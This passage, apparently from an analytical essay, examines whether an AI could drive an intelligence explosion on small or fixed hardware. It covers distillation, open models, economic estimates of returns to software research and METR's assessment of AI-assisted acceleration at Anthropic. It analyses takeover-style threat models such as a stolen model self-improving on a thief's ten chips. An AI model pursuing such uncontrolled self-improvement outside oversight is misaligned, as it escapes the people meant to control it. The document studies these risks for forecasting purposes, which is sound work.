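Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate, based on the work of Ho and colleagues, that training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They tested the main inventions of the period on small models using ablation experiments, in which a researcher removes one feature from a modern system and measures how much worse it gets. Together, these inventions accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. Others that they hadn't tested, but other researchers had, accounted for a further gain of less than 10 times. Multiplied together, the two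 gains come to less than 100 times, which leaves a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for it by training models of different sizes. The most important comparison was between the LSTM, the leading design for language models in the mid-2010s, and the transformer, which replaced it. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A transformer can look back directly at every earlier word. The transformer had only a modest advantage on small models, but the advantage grew with model size. When they extended this trend to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the switch to transformers. Nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale, so much of this figure is extrapolation, but the result for small models doesn't depend on extrapolation.

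Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error falls as a power of the compute used to train it, and that the exponent is 25% larger for the new method than for the old one. If the new method uses compute C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^1.25 to match it. The new method's advantage is the ratio of these two amounts, which grows as C^0.25. The advantage therefore grows tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in compute and shrinks tenfold with every 10,000-fold cut.

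If the new program from the opening example has a 1,000-fold advantage over the old one on 1,000 chips, its advantage on one chip is only about 178-fold. Its effective compute on one chip is then about 178, so the small machine no longer matches the old program on the large one. If T is 1,000, the small system hasn't reached it.

Sherry and Thompson found that throughout computer science, as with neural networks, better algorithms have brought larger gains on larger problems. One of their examples is searching a collection for the item that most closely resembles a given one. The best method is about 15 times as fast as the original for a hundred items and about 4 million times as fast for a hundred million. The typical family of algorithms improved by 6% a year for problems with a thousand items and 28% a year for problems with a billion.

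Programs that play Go have a similar history. In the 1990s the strongest ones relied on knowledge that programmers wrote by hand, and a faster computer barely improved them. In the 2000s programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it. Each doubling of computing power then made the programs stronger. The new method would have been much less impressive on a slow machine.

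This may help explain why algorithms and hardware have improved at such similar rates in so many fields. If many ideas become useful only on big machines, better hardware will make algorithms appear to improve too. Some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress would then be the result of growth in computing power, and it would disappear on a modest machine.

It also makes the best methods harder for the owner of a small machine to find. Someone with one chip could have tried the transformer, seen little improvement and gone back to the LSTM. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how much researchers can learn about the largest systems from experiments with little compute. They note that people can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better ways of doing so may be possible.

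This objection is limited by the fact that Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute used for training. Once somebody has trained a transformer on a large cluster, users can run it on a much smaller machine without losing what it learned. Scale-dependent improvement is therefore a serious obstacle to developing a dangerous AI in a basement, but much less of one to running it there.

### Small models that learn from large ones

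Distillation means training a small model, called the student, on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google gave the technique its name in 2015.

The developer first trains the teacher in the usual way, at great expense, then gives it many questions and records its answers. If the answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, the developer can throw away the wrong ones. The student then predicts the teacher's answer to each question, one piece of text at a time. Whenever a prediction differs from the teacher's answer, the training program slightly adjusts the student's parameters to bring it closer. After many such adjustments, the student can answer new questions without the teacher, using far less memory and calculation than the teacher would.

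This works well because a teacher can provide more information than just the right answer. Given a photograph of a husky, it might assign a probability of 90% to a husky, 9% to a wolf and almost nothing to a teapot. The student learns from these probabilities that huskies look like wolves, which it could not learn from the label "husky" alone. With language models, the student can also copy the steps the teacher took to reach its answer.

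In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a large model, R1, to reason at length by rewarding it for correct solutions. It then tried two ways of improving a smaller model with 32 billion parameters. The smaller model solved 47% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition after the same kind of reward-based training, and 73% after training on R1's answers instead. It was evidently big enough to acquire the skill, but it learned much better from a large model than by its own trial and error.

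The same thing happens in Go. A commenter on Christiano's proposal for a chess experiment pointed out that KataGo, a modern program, plays at the level of a strong amateur on a single processor core while hardly looking ahead. Older programs couldn't reach this level even on large clusters. KataGo's network is so good because it learned from an enormous number of games against itself, which nobody could have run on the hardware of twenty years ago. The commenter concluded that the improvement came mainly from hardware that made neural networks practical. Christiano replied that how fast people improve one kind of software is still some guide to how fast they improve another.

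Distillation shows that a small machine can run an ability that once seemed to require a large one, but not that anyone could have found the ability without the large one. This is a big qualification to premise 3, although it does little to address worries about theft or leaks.

### Open models

The developer of an open model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, while a closed model stays on its owner's computers. The time the best open models take to match the best closed ones is a rough measure of how long only a few companies have an ability.

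Epoch estimated in late 2025 that open models were only about three months behind the best models on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, most of which are open, had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. These estimates depend on the tests used, and a developer can make a model look better by preparing it for well-known tests.

Open models can still be large, however. Some of the best have around a trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up about a terabyte of memory, roughly 40 times what the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate can hold. Models that can run on a gaming card are a better measure for the small-AI argument. In August 2025, Epoch found that the best models that fitted on one such card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier.

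If this continues, any level of ability that large systems reach will be available on home computers about a year later, including the level at which AI can drive its own improvement. It is less clear from these figures whether small systems could reach that level first. Open developers learn from published research and can train on the outputs of closed models, and many of them own large clusters. We would expect a lag of a few months if small systems followed large ones closely, so the lag gives no reason to expect a small system to overtake them.

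A year is also a long time if the feedback loop is fast. In the earlier model with r at 1.2, the large machine could finish its explosion in about 14 months, so the first small copies might appear only shortly before then.

### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

A few very small systems were developed without relying on a larger one. The best known is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described in *Less is More* (2025). It has about 7 million parameters, less than 1/100,000 as many as the largest language models.

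It makes up for its size by using the same small network repeatedly. The network keeps a draft answer and working notes. It reads the puzzle, the draft and the notes, improves the notes several times, and then uses them to correct the draft. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. After training on only 1,000 difficult Sudoku puzzles, it solved 87% of new ones. On ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver must work out the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares from a few examples, it scored 45%, higher than several of the leading language models of the time.

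Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the model from scratch on a handful of chips, without a teacher model, so it is a clearer example of a better method replacing hardware than any distilled model. It also shows that repeated computation can partly replace parameters, so a small program may be capable of more than its size suggests.

But each version of the network can do only one kind of puzzle. The one that solves Sudoku can't read a sentence, write a program or plan an experiment. Pocket calculators beat people at arithmetic decades ago with almost no hardware, but that wasn't evidence that general intelligence would need equally little. The language models that the network beat could also do thousands of other things, and that breadth may account for most of their parameters. An equally small network that was good at AI research would be much more worrying.

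### Whether deep learning proved Yudkowsky wrong

Since Yudkowsky made his guess about desktop computers in 2008, AI has advanced mainly through deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and developers have used more and more computing power. Some critics consider this a clear defeat for Yudkowsky and think Hanson, who expected AI to require great resources and a vast store of knowledge, understood the situation better.

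Yudkowsky's defenders distinguish between running a mind and finding one. Training is a search through an enormous number of possible settings for a network's parameters. That search takes a warehouse full of chips, but a laptop can run some of the resulting networks. On this view, training takes so much computing power because developers don't already know how to make a machine think, so the amount they use is little evidence of how much hardware a mind needs.

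Critics reply that the models on people's laptops are not the best ones. In 2023, when this argument took place, Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA ran on ordinary computers but was much worse than Meta's 65-billion-parameter version, which was much worse than GPT-4. The smaller model also couldn't keep learning from experience, which is a large part of what a mind does. Yudkowsky had been talking about a human-level mind on 2008 hardware, so a weaker model that has stopped learning, running on hardware fifteen years newer, does little to prove him right.

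Small models have improved greatly since 2023, which weakens the first of these complaints. The complaint about dates still holds, because nobody has made a desktop computer from 2008 do anything close to what Yudkowsky described.

His defenders also answer that the growth of language models is not evidence about a mind that somebody designed with real understanding. That is true, but if every large system is taken to show only that its makers were ignorant, no amount of experience with large systems could count against his claim.

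His claim about the least hardware that a mind could run on is still open, and distillation makes it look somewhat more plausible than it did in 2008. His expectation about how people would get there has held up badly, because so far they have found powerful programs by using huge machines and made them smaller afterwards. A defender of the small-AI argument can accept this order, but then the first AI to reach T will probably be large.

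## Economic estimates of self-improvement on fixed hardware

Suppose the first AI able to drive its own improvement runs on a large machine, and its owner buys no more chips. Whether progress then speeds up or dies away depends on r, the returns to software research, and on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Researchers have tried to estimate both from the history of AI. Their central estimates of r run from about 0.8 to 4, a range that includes 1, the dividing line between speeding up and dying away. Their estimates of how well thinking can make up for missing experiments contradict each other.

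### Papers and doublings

In their report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain r with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Suppose it takes two papers to double the AI's efficiency. The same chips can now run two copies, which write two papers a month. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four copies need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out.

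Now suppose the number of papers needed rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. In the first case r is about 0.63, and in the second it is about 1.7.

Researchers estimate r for real software by dividing the growth rate of its efficiency by the growth rate of the effort to improve it. The typical family of algorithms in Sherry and Thompson's study improved by 28% a year on very large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year over several decades. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson advise treating this figure with particular caution. Sherry and Thompson's figure for small problems, 6% a year, would give an r slightly below 1.

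Epoch has made more careful estimates for particular areas of software.

| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed to learn by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems, but its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Only one of the three 90% intervals is entirely above 1.

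These figures mostly measure how little computing power people need to train a system to a fixed score. Eth and Davidson therefore raise them by up to a factor of two for improvements that developers make after the main training run and for faster ways of running a model, and by perhaps another factor of two for new abilities. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the researchers behind the historical data had more computing power every year and AIs on fixed hardware would not. Each increase in computing power may have given those researchers a new set of easy improvements to find.

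The final range is balanced around 1, so it gives little evidence about whether the true value is above or below 1. The adjustments are also judgement calls, and any one of them is large enough to change the predicted outcome from self-improvement that fizzles out to an intelligence explosion.

Software could improve quickly at first even if progress later fizzles out. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software would still become about 30 times better in a little under a year. If r is 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, each later doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the second would take 19 days and the fifth less than five days.

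Eth and Davidson add that because r falls as software approaches its limits, it is more likely to be above 1 if AI takes over research early. This weighs against Sandberg's reasoning that an early arrival means a gradual takeoff. An early AI has less spare hardware than a late one but more software improvements left to find.

### How much progress could fit into a year

In a follow-up report for Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate how dramatic an intelligence explosion would be. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies the company's research labour by 900 while its stock of chips stays the same.

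Such numbers are plausible for a leading company. Chan and colleagues base their figure of at least millions of artificial researchers on an estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI models produced about half a million tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives 20 million researchers, or two million if the result is ten times too high.

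The Forethought model's results depend mainly on three inputs. The first is the initial speed-up, which Davidson and Houlden put between 2 and 32 times the recent pace of software progress, with a median of 8. The second is r, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is how much software can improve on fixed hardware before it reaches its limits. They guess between a million-fold and 10^16-fold, and call this a massive remaining uncertainty.

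The estimate of the initial speed-up rests partly on the opinions of five AI researchers. Asked how much faster overall progress would be with this much extra labour, they gave answers between 2 and 20 times, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert this into a tenfold speed-up in software because they assume that software has contributed half of recent progress. When the five researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. The sample is small, and none of the researchers has experience of a laboratory with 900 times its present staff.

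Davidson and Houlden then ran the model many times, drawing the inputs at random from their ranges.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

OpenAI took roughly three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. To fit three years of overall progress into one year without more chips, the AIs would have to make six years' worth of software progress. Davidson and Houlden warn against trusting the exact numbers. They take more seriously the broad conclusion that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast, but won't be thirty times as fast without a completely new kind of AI.

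The 60% figure depends less on self-sustaining acceleration than it may seem to. At the median initial speed-up of 8, a company would make eight years of software progress in one year even if the pace never rose again. That equals four years of overall progress, which already passes the three-year threshold. The initial speed-up comes from having enough chips to run hundreds of times as many researchers as before, which the owner of a single chip can't do.

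### When ideas need experiments

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. The Forethought model assumes that doubling the amount of thinking always raises research output by the same percentage, however few experiments there are. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, neither input can replace the other, just as extra wheels are useless to a carmaker without more car bodies. If σ is well above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. The Forethought assumption corresponds to a σ of 1.

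The table shows what happens to research output if a company gets 1,000 times as much thinking but no extra compute for experiments. The calculation gives the two inputs equal importance at the start.

| σ | Research output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 330 |

The last value is one of two estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the most direct attempt to measure σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

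Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips for each employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change the ratio. The elasticity, σ, is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when relative wages rise by 1%. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. On this estimate, thinking and compute are strong substitutes.

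Their other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. As a company's best models get bigger, so do tests at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of full-size tests it could run. Over the decade, each calculation became cheaper, but each full-size test became more expensive because it needed so many more calculations. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from 0. A σ near 0 implies that extra thinking adds almost nothing without more full-size tests.

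If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion on fixed hardware is the usual one, that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, the supply of experiments caps research, however many AIs are working on it. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if ideas got easier to find, in which case human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is solid. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of full-size tests constant by assumption, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. The second calculation also uses training compute to help explain a third of training compute divided by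 staff numbers, so part of its close fit is built in. The first estimate is doubtful because adding training compute to the calculation changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the simpler version was right.

### A brilliant thief with ten chips

Suppose σ is near 0 and a thief with ten chips steals the model from the earlier example, which the company trained on 10,000 chips for three months and can run on ten. The AI already has more good ideas than it could ever use, so more thinking doesn't speed up its progress. It can test an idea only by training a new full-size model. On ten chips that takes 3,000 months, or 250 years, even if the AI stops thinking to free the chips for the test.

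If the AI can learn just as much from models a thousandth of the size, each test takes the thief only three months, but the company can run 1,000 such tests in that time. Whitfill and Wu also point out that a fixed ability to learn from small tests doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the ceiling once, so the AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests to change those conditions.

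A program originally trained on a small machine would also need little hardware for its full-size tests, so a shortage of chips wouldn't set it back compared with a large system. The result is therefore much worse for a stolen copy of a giant model than for the brain-like AI that Byrnes imagines.

Eth and Davidson list several ways around the shortage of experiments. One is to experiment on smaller models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AIs with plenty of time to think could also find mistakes before running a test, choose more informative tests and stop each one as soon as the answer was clear. They could also focus on improvements that need little compute, such as better instructions and tools for an existing model. These are good reasons to doubt that σ is exactly 0, but they don't establish that it's above 1.

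The deeper disagreement is about whether better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Eth and Davidson argue that if someone finds a way to train a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can run GPT-3-sized experiments. Whitfill and Wu reply in effect that the same discovery also increases the effective compute of the company's next big model, so its chips can still run only as many full-size tests as before. Each argument is right for the size of experiment it considers. Which one matters more depends on how much developers can learn about their next model from tests at the scale of earlier ones, and Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence on this is mixed.

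Data may also run short. Developers have relied heavily on text from the internet, but Chan and colleagues report that the supply is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. People may struggle to provide useful examples for an AI that is already better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by letting models learn from their own successful attempts, as DeepSeek did with R1. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI can change a program, run it and see whether it improved. In biology, testing a change might take months and cost a lot of money.

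An AI that learns from its own attempts needs computation for every attempt, including the failures. Learning this way therefore turns a shortage of data partly into a shortage of compute, which is another disadvantage for a small machine trying to improve by itself.

### Cheaper work and new abilities

All the estimates of r so far treat AI progress as a single number, as does the argument for the small AI, which multiplies A by C. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits progress into efficiency and capability, as Forethought does, but defines them differently. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If AI needs less compute for the same work, a company can run more artificial researchers, but they all get stuck on the same tasks.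 Learning a new task removes one of these obstacles without adding researchers.

The usual model measures research effort with a single number, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the usual model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does, which is hard to believe.

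Let L be the number of human researchers, X the amount of work a company's chips can do, measured in researchers, and α the share of research tasks that AI can do. Total research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This holds until α reaches X/(L + X). Beyond that point, the chips have so many tasks to cover that people help with some of them again, and R is L + X. In this formula, σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, not how easily thinking can replace experiments. Nobody has measured it, so Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from a model of AI's effects on the economy.

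Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers. The table shows the company's research output, calculated with the formula and again measured in researchers, before and after AI becomes ten times as efficient.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Chips do the work of 9,000 | Chips do the work of 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,200 | 5,400 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 64,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 91,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises output by less than a third, because people still have to do the other half. Even infinitely many chips would raise output to only about that of 5,900 workers. If AI learns more tasks without becoming more efficient, output stops rising once it matches that of the 10,000 workers the company has in total. Reaching the output of 91,000 workers takes both kinds of progress.

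### The two conditions for an explosion

To find out when progress feeds on itself, Tadepalli ties both kinds of progress to one underlying level of AI technology. Call this level M. Its growth rate g follows the same law as before, but the other two equations are new:

g = δ × R^λ × M^(−β)

X = c × Z × M^η

1 − α = M^(−μ)

Here δ and c are constants, and Z is the fixed stock of chips that run AI researchers. The exponent η (eta) determines how quickly AI gets cheaper as technology advances, and μ (mu) determines how quickly the share of tasks left to people shrinks.

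If AI labour limits research, R grows in step with X, so the term R^λ grows as M^(λη). Progress accelerates if this growth outpaces the growing difficulty of new ideas, which requires λη to be greater than β. If AI labour is abundant, human labour is the limit. The most research the company can do is then L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), which grows as M^(μ/(1−σ)), so progress accelerates if λμ/(1−σ) is greater than β.

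In the long run the slower kind of progress holds back the other, so an explosion needs both of these to exceed 1:

r_E = λη/β (efficiency)

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) (capability)

The first is the r of earlier studies, applied to the cost of running AI, and the second is new. In this model, people can keep some research tasks forever, provided that their share shrinks quickly enough.

Whitfill and Wu ruled out an explosion for practically any σ below 1, while Tadepalli allows one at 0.61, because their models have different scarce inputs. Tadepalli's is human labour, which becomes less necessary as AI learns more tasks, whereas Whitfill and Wu's is experiments, and no advance in AI reduces the need for them. Tadepalli leaves experiments out, so a favourable result would show only that a shortage of researchers won't prevent an explosion.

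### Putting numbers on the two conditions

To estimate how fast AI efficiency grows, Tadepalli combines four measurements, giving half the weight to the first row of the table and a sixth to each of the others. The combined estimate is that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. The leading companies' staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year. In the continuous growth rates economists use, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so r_E is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The last column shows the r_E that each measurement would give on its own.

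| What the measurement covers | Gain per year | r_E |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Compute to train language models to a fixed score | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| Compute to train image recognition to a fixed score | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times | 0.1 |

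The last row comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who attributed nearly all the progress their experiments could explain to methods that work best on big machines. Leaving it out would raise the combined r_E to about 1.24. For the owner of a huge data centre, 0.1 is probably much too low, because they could still use new methods that need a big machine. It may be more accurate for someone trying to start an intelligence explosion on one chip, though it is based on the computing power needed to train a model, not to run one.

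Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. To convert this into a share of research work, Tadepalli used the split of hours between short and long tasks in METR's tests, and estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the growth that came from extra training compute, Tadepalli gets an r_C of 3.45.

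This estimate of r_C looks comfortably above 1, but there is little evidence for long tasks. Only 15 of the tasks behind the estimate took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, while a real research project can take months. Starting the estimate from tasks of one hour instead of four would lower r_C to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 would lower it by about the same amount, and making both changes would lower it to 0.54.

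Ord gives another reason for caution about time horizons, which he compares to the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. A model's horizon could become infinite if it stopped making mistakes on the kinds of tasks METR tests. The model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and AI research may need both.

Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. In 37% capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, in 7% the reverse was true, and in 7% both fell short. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since the data are too noisy and old to estimate that probability. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome,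 nearly twice as much as knowing all the other inputs together.

### What two numbers do to the threshold

If efficiency and capability can't replace each other, two systems with the same effective compute may have quite different abilities. In the opening example, a program with an A of 1,000 on one chip matched a program with an A of 1 on 1,000 chips. Suppose the new program does exactly what the old one did with a thousandth of the computation. The two systems then do the same amount of the same work and fail at the same tasks. If the old system was short of T because it couldn't choose a good research question, the new one is too, and further efficiency gains won't help it.

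This applies to most of the small models that people run at home. Distillation raises efficiency by reducing the computing power an ability requires, but it doesn't usually teach the student model anything its teacher couldn't do. A developer who distills the leading models can therefore get by with much smaller hardware without getting any closer to a model that can do the remaining research tasks.

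Having no human staff is an even bigger problem for an AI on a small machine in this model. If human labor, L, is 0 and there is even one kind of task the AI can't do, its research output is 0, however efficiently it does the others. The real world is probably less strict, since a researcher can sometimes work around a missing step. Still, the lone AI has to be able to do all the work itself to set off an explosion, while the company's AI can leave part of it to people.

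Tadepalli's model omits two cases that someone could use to argue that a small AI could be dangerous. The model counts doing a task better as a gain in efficiency, so an AI that chose research directions far more wisely than any person would count only as a more efficient one. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also leaves out the case where AI can do every research task. If an AI could do them all on one chip, its progress would no longer depend on people, only on efficiency and experiments.

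### Why the estimates disagree

None of these researchers claims to have shown that software can drive an explosion on fixed hardware, or to have ruled it out. They mostly agree about the mechanism but disagree about what to count, and r is so close to 1 that each choice can change whether they predict an explosion.

One such choice is whose effort counts as research. Tadepalli uses the staff of leading companies, which has more than doubled each year, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector has grown by only about 23% a year. Dividing the same rate of efficiency progress by that figure would give an r above 4, a violent explosion. If we also count compute for experiments as research effort, the total has grown faster than staff alone and r falls to 0.8, a fizzle. Ho and Whitfill faced the same problem when they counted published authors, because a narrow definition of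 the field leaves out people whose ideas contributed to it and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing.

It is also hard to separate the contribution of thinking from that of hardware. Chan and colleagues point out that the number of researchers and the amount of compute grew together throughout the period behind these estimates, so improvements that depend on scale may have made the published values of r too high for a world with a fixed number of chips.

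Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two thirds of what AI companies spend on research. If σ is 1 and each input contributes in proportion to its cost, an r of 0.8 with both compute and thinking growing falls to about 0.27 when only thinking grows. This rough estimate is on the low side because it ignores new abilities. Davidson and Houlden account for both limited compute and AIs becoming smarter, and their median estimate of r is 1.2.

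Chan and colleagues also give reasons why r might be higher than the published estimates. For example, a more capable AI could be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, which is Tadepalli's point about Radford. But economists have tested their growth equations on industries that improve by a few percent a year, and the equations may not hold when progress is many times faster.

Even a reliable value of r wouldn't determine how fast an explosion would be, because r is the ratio of λ to β, and the pace depends on the gap between them. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed near its published values, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They use an average λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, but in the usual form of the growth law λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.6 and r is the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.

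Ord questions a more basic assumption of all these models, that progress follows a particular kind of equation in which growth that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity at some date. Other equations fit the same early data but behave differently later. For example, suppose an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, its ability would never become infinite, though a reader of the economic models might expect it to do so soon. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the equation. An r above 1 is therefore weaker evidence for an explosion than it looks.

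It may be more useful to measure the feedback loop as it develops. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2026) ask when AI will be able to keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human staff or compute. Chan and colleagues drew on that work in judging that AI had not yet reached that point, and they add that newer systems are probably approaching it. To make a better estimate, outsiders would need to know how AI companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI, but only the companies currently have that information.

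## What the AI companies' own research shows so far

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let outsiders examine some of this information. METR, whose time horizons Tadepalli used to measure capability, spent eleven weeks studying the company. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. How this bears on the small-AI argument depends on whether the help arrived suddenly or gradually, and whether it came with less hardware or more.

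### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) at Anthropic's invitation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the process began earlier in the year because the company expected progress to keep accelerating. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied the test scores of unreleased models, the compute used for training, staff numbers and records of how much the company used AI.

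METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project put the true figure at about two, compared with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Their estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that a computer or a language model can grade.

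Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The lower figure may be because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic prepares its models less for well-known tests than its competitors do. Even at 1.4, Anthropic would be making almost seventeen months of progress in a year.

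METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has exactly doubled, AI's help alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. METR calls this guess very uncertain, and readers can do little to check it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

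McCandlish accepted that these redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving its models and making them safe. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

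Still, before they saw the data, METR's staff thought a large acceleration would be surprising. They reasoned that ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to increase enormously. The evidence changed most of their minds, though some disagreement remained.

### Faster researchers and a faster company

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR does. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used the company's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's speed isn't the same as the company's.

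Both figures could be right. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and the other half waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and changes nothing else, she finishes her work in 54% of the time, so her output rises by a factor of about 1.8.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead used the amount of code to estimate the gain. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa put this figure into several economic models of research, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. But his calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote most of it. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree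 with his conclusion.

These figures differ mainly because they measure different stages of the work. AI can greatly increase the amount of code written without increasing research output as much, and a company can do more research without its models improving at the same rate. The relevant measure for premise 1 is how much faster the models themselves improve.

### One level or many

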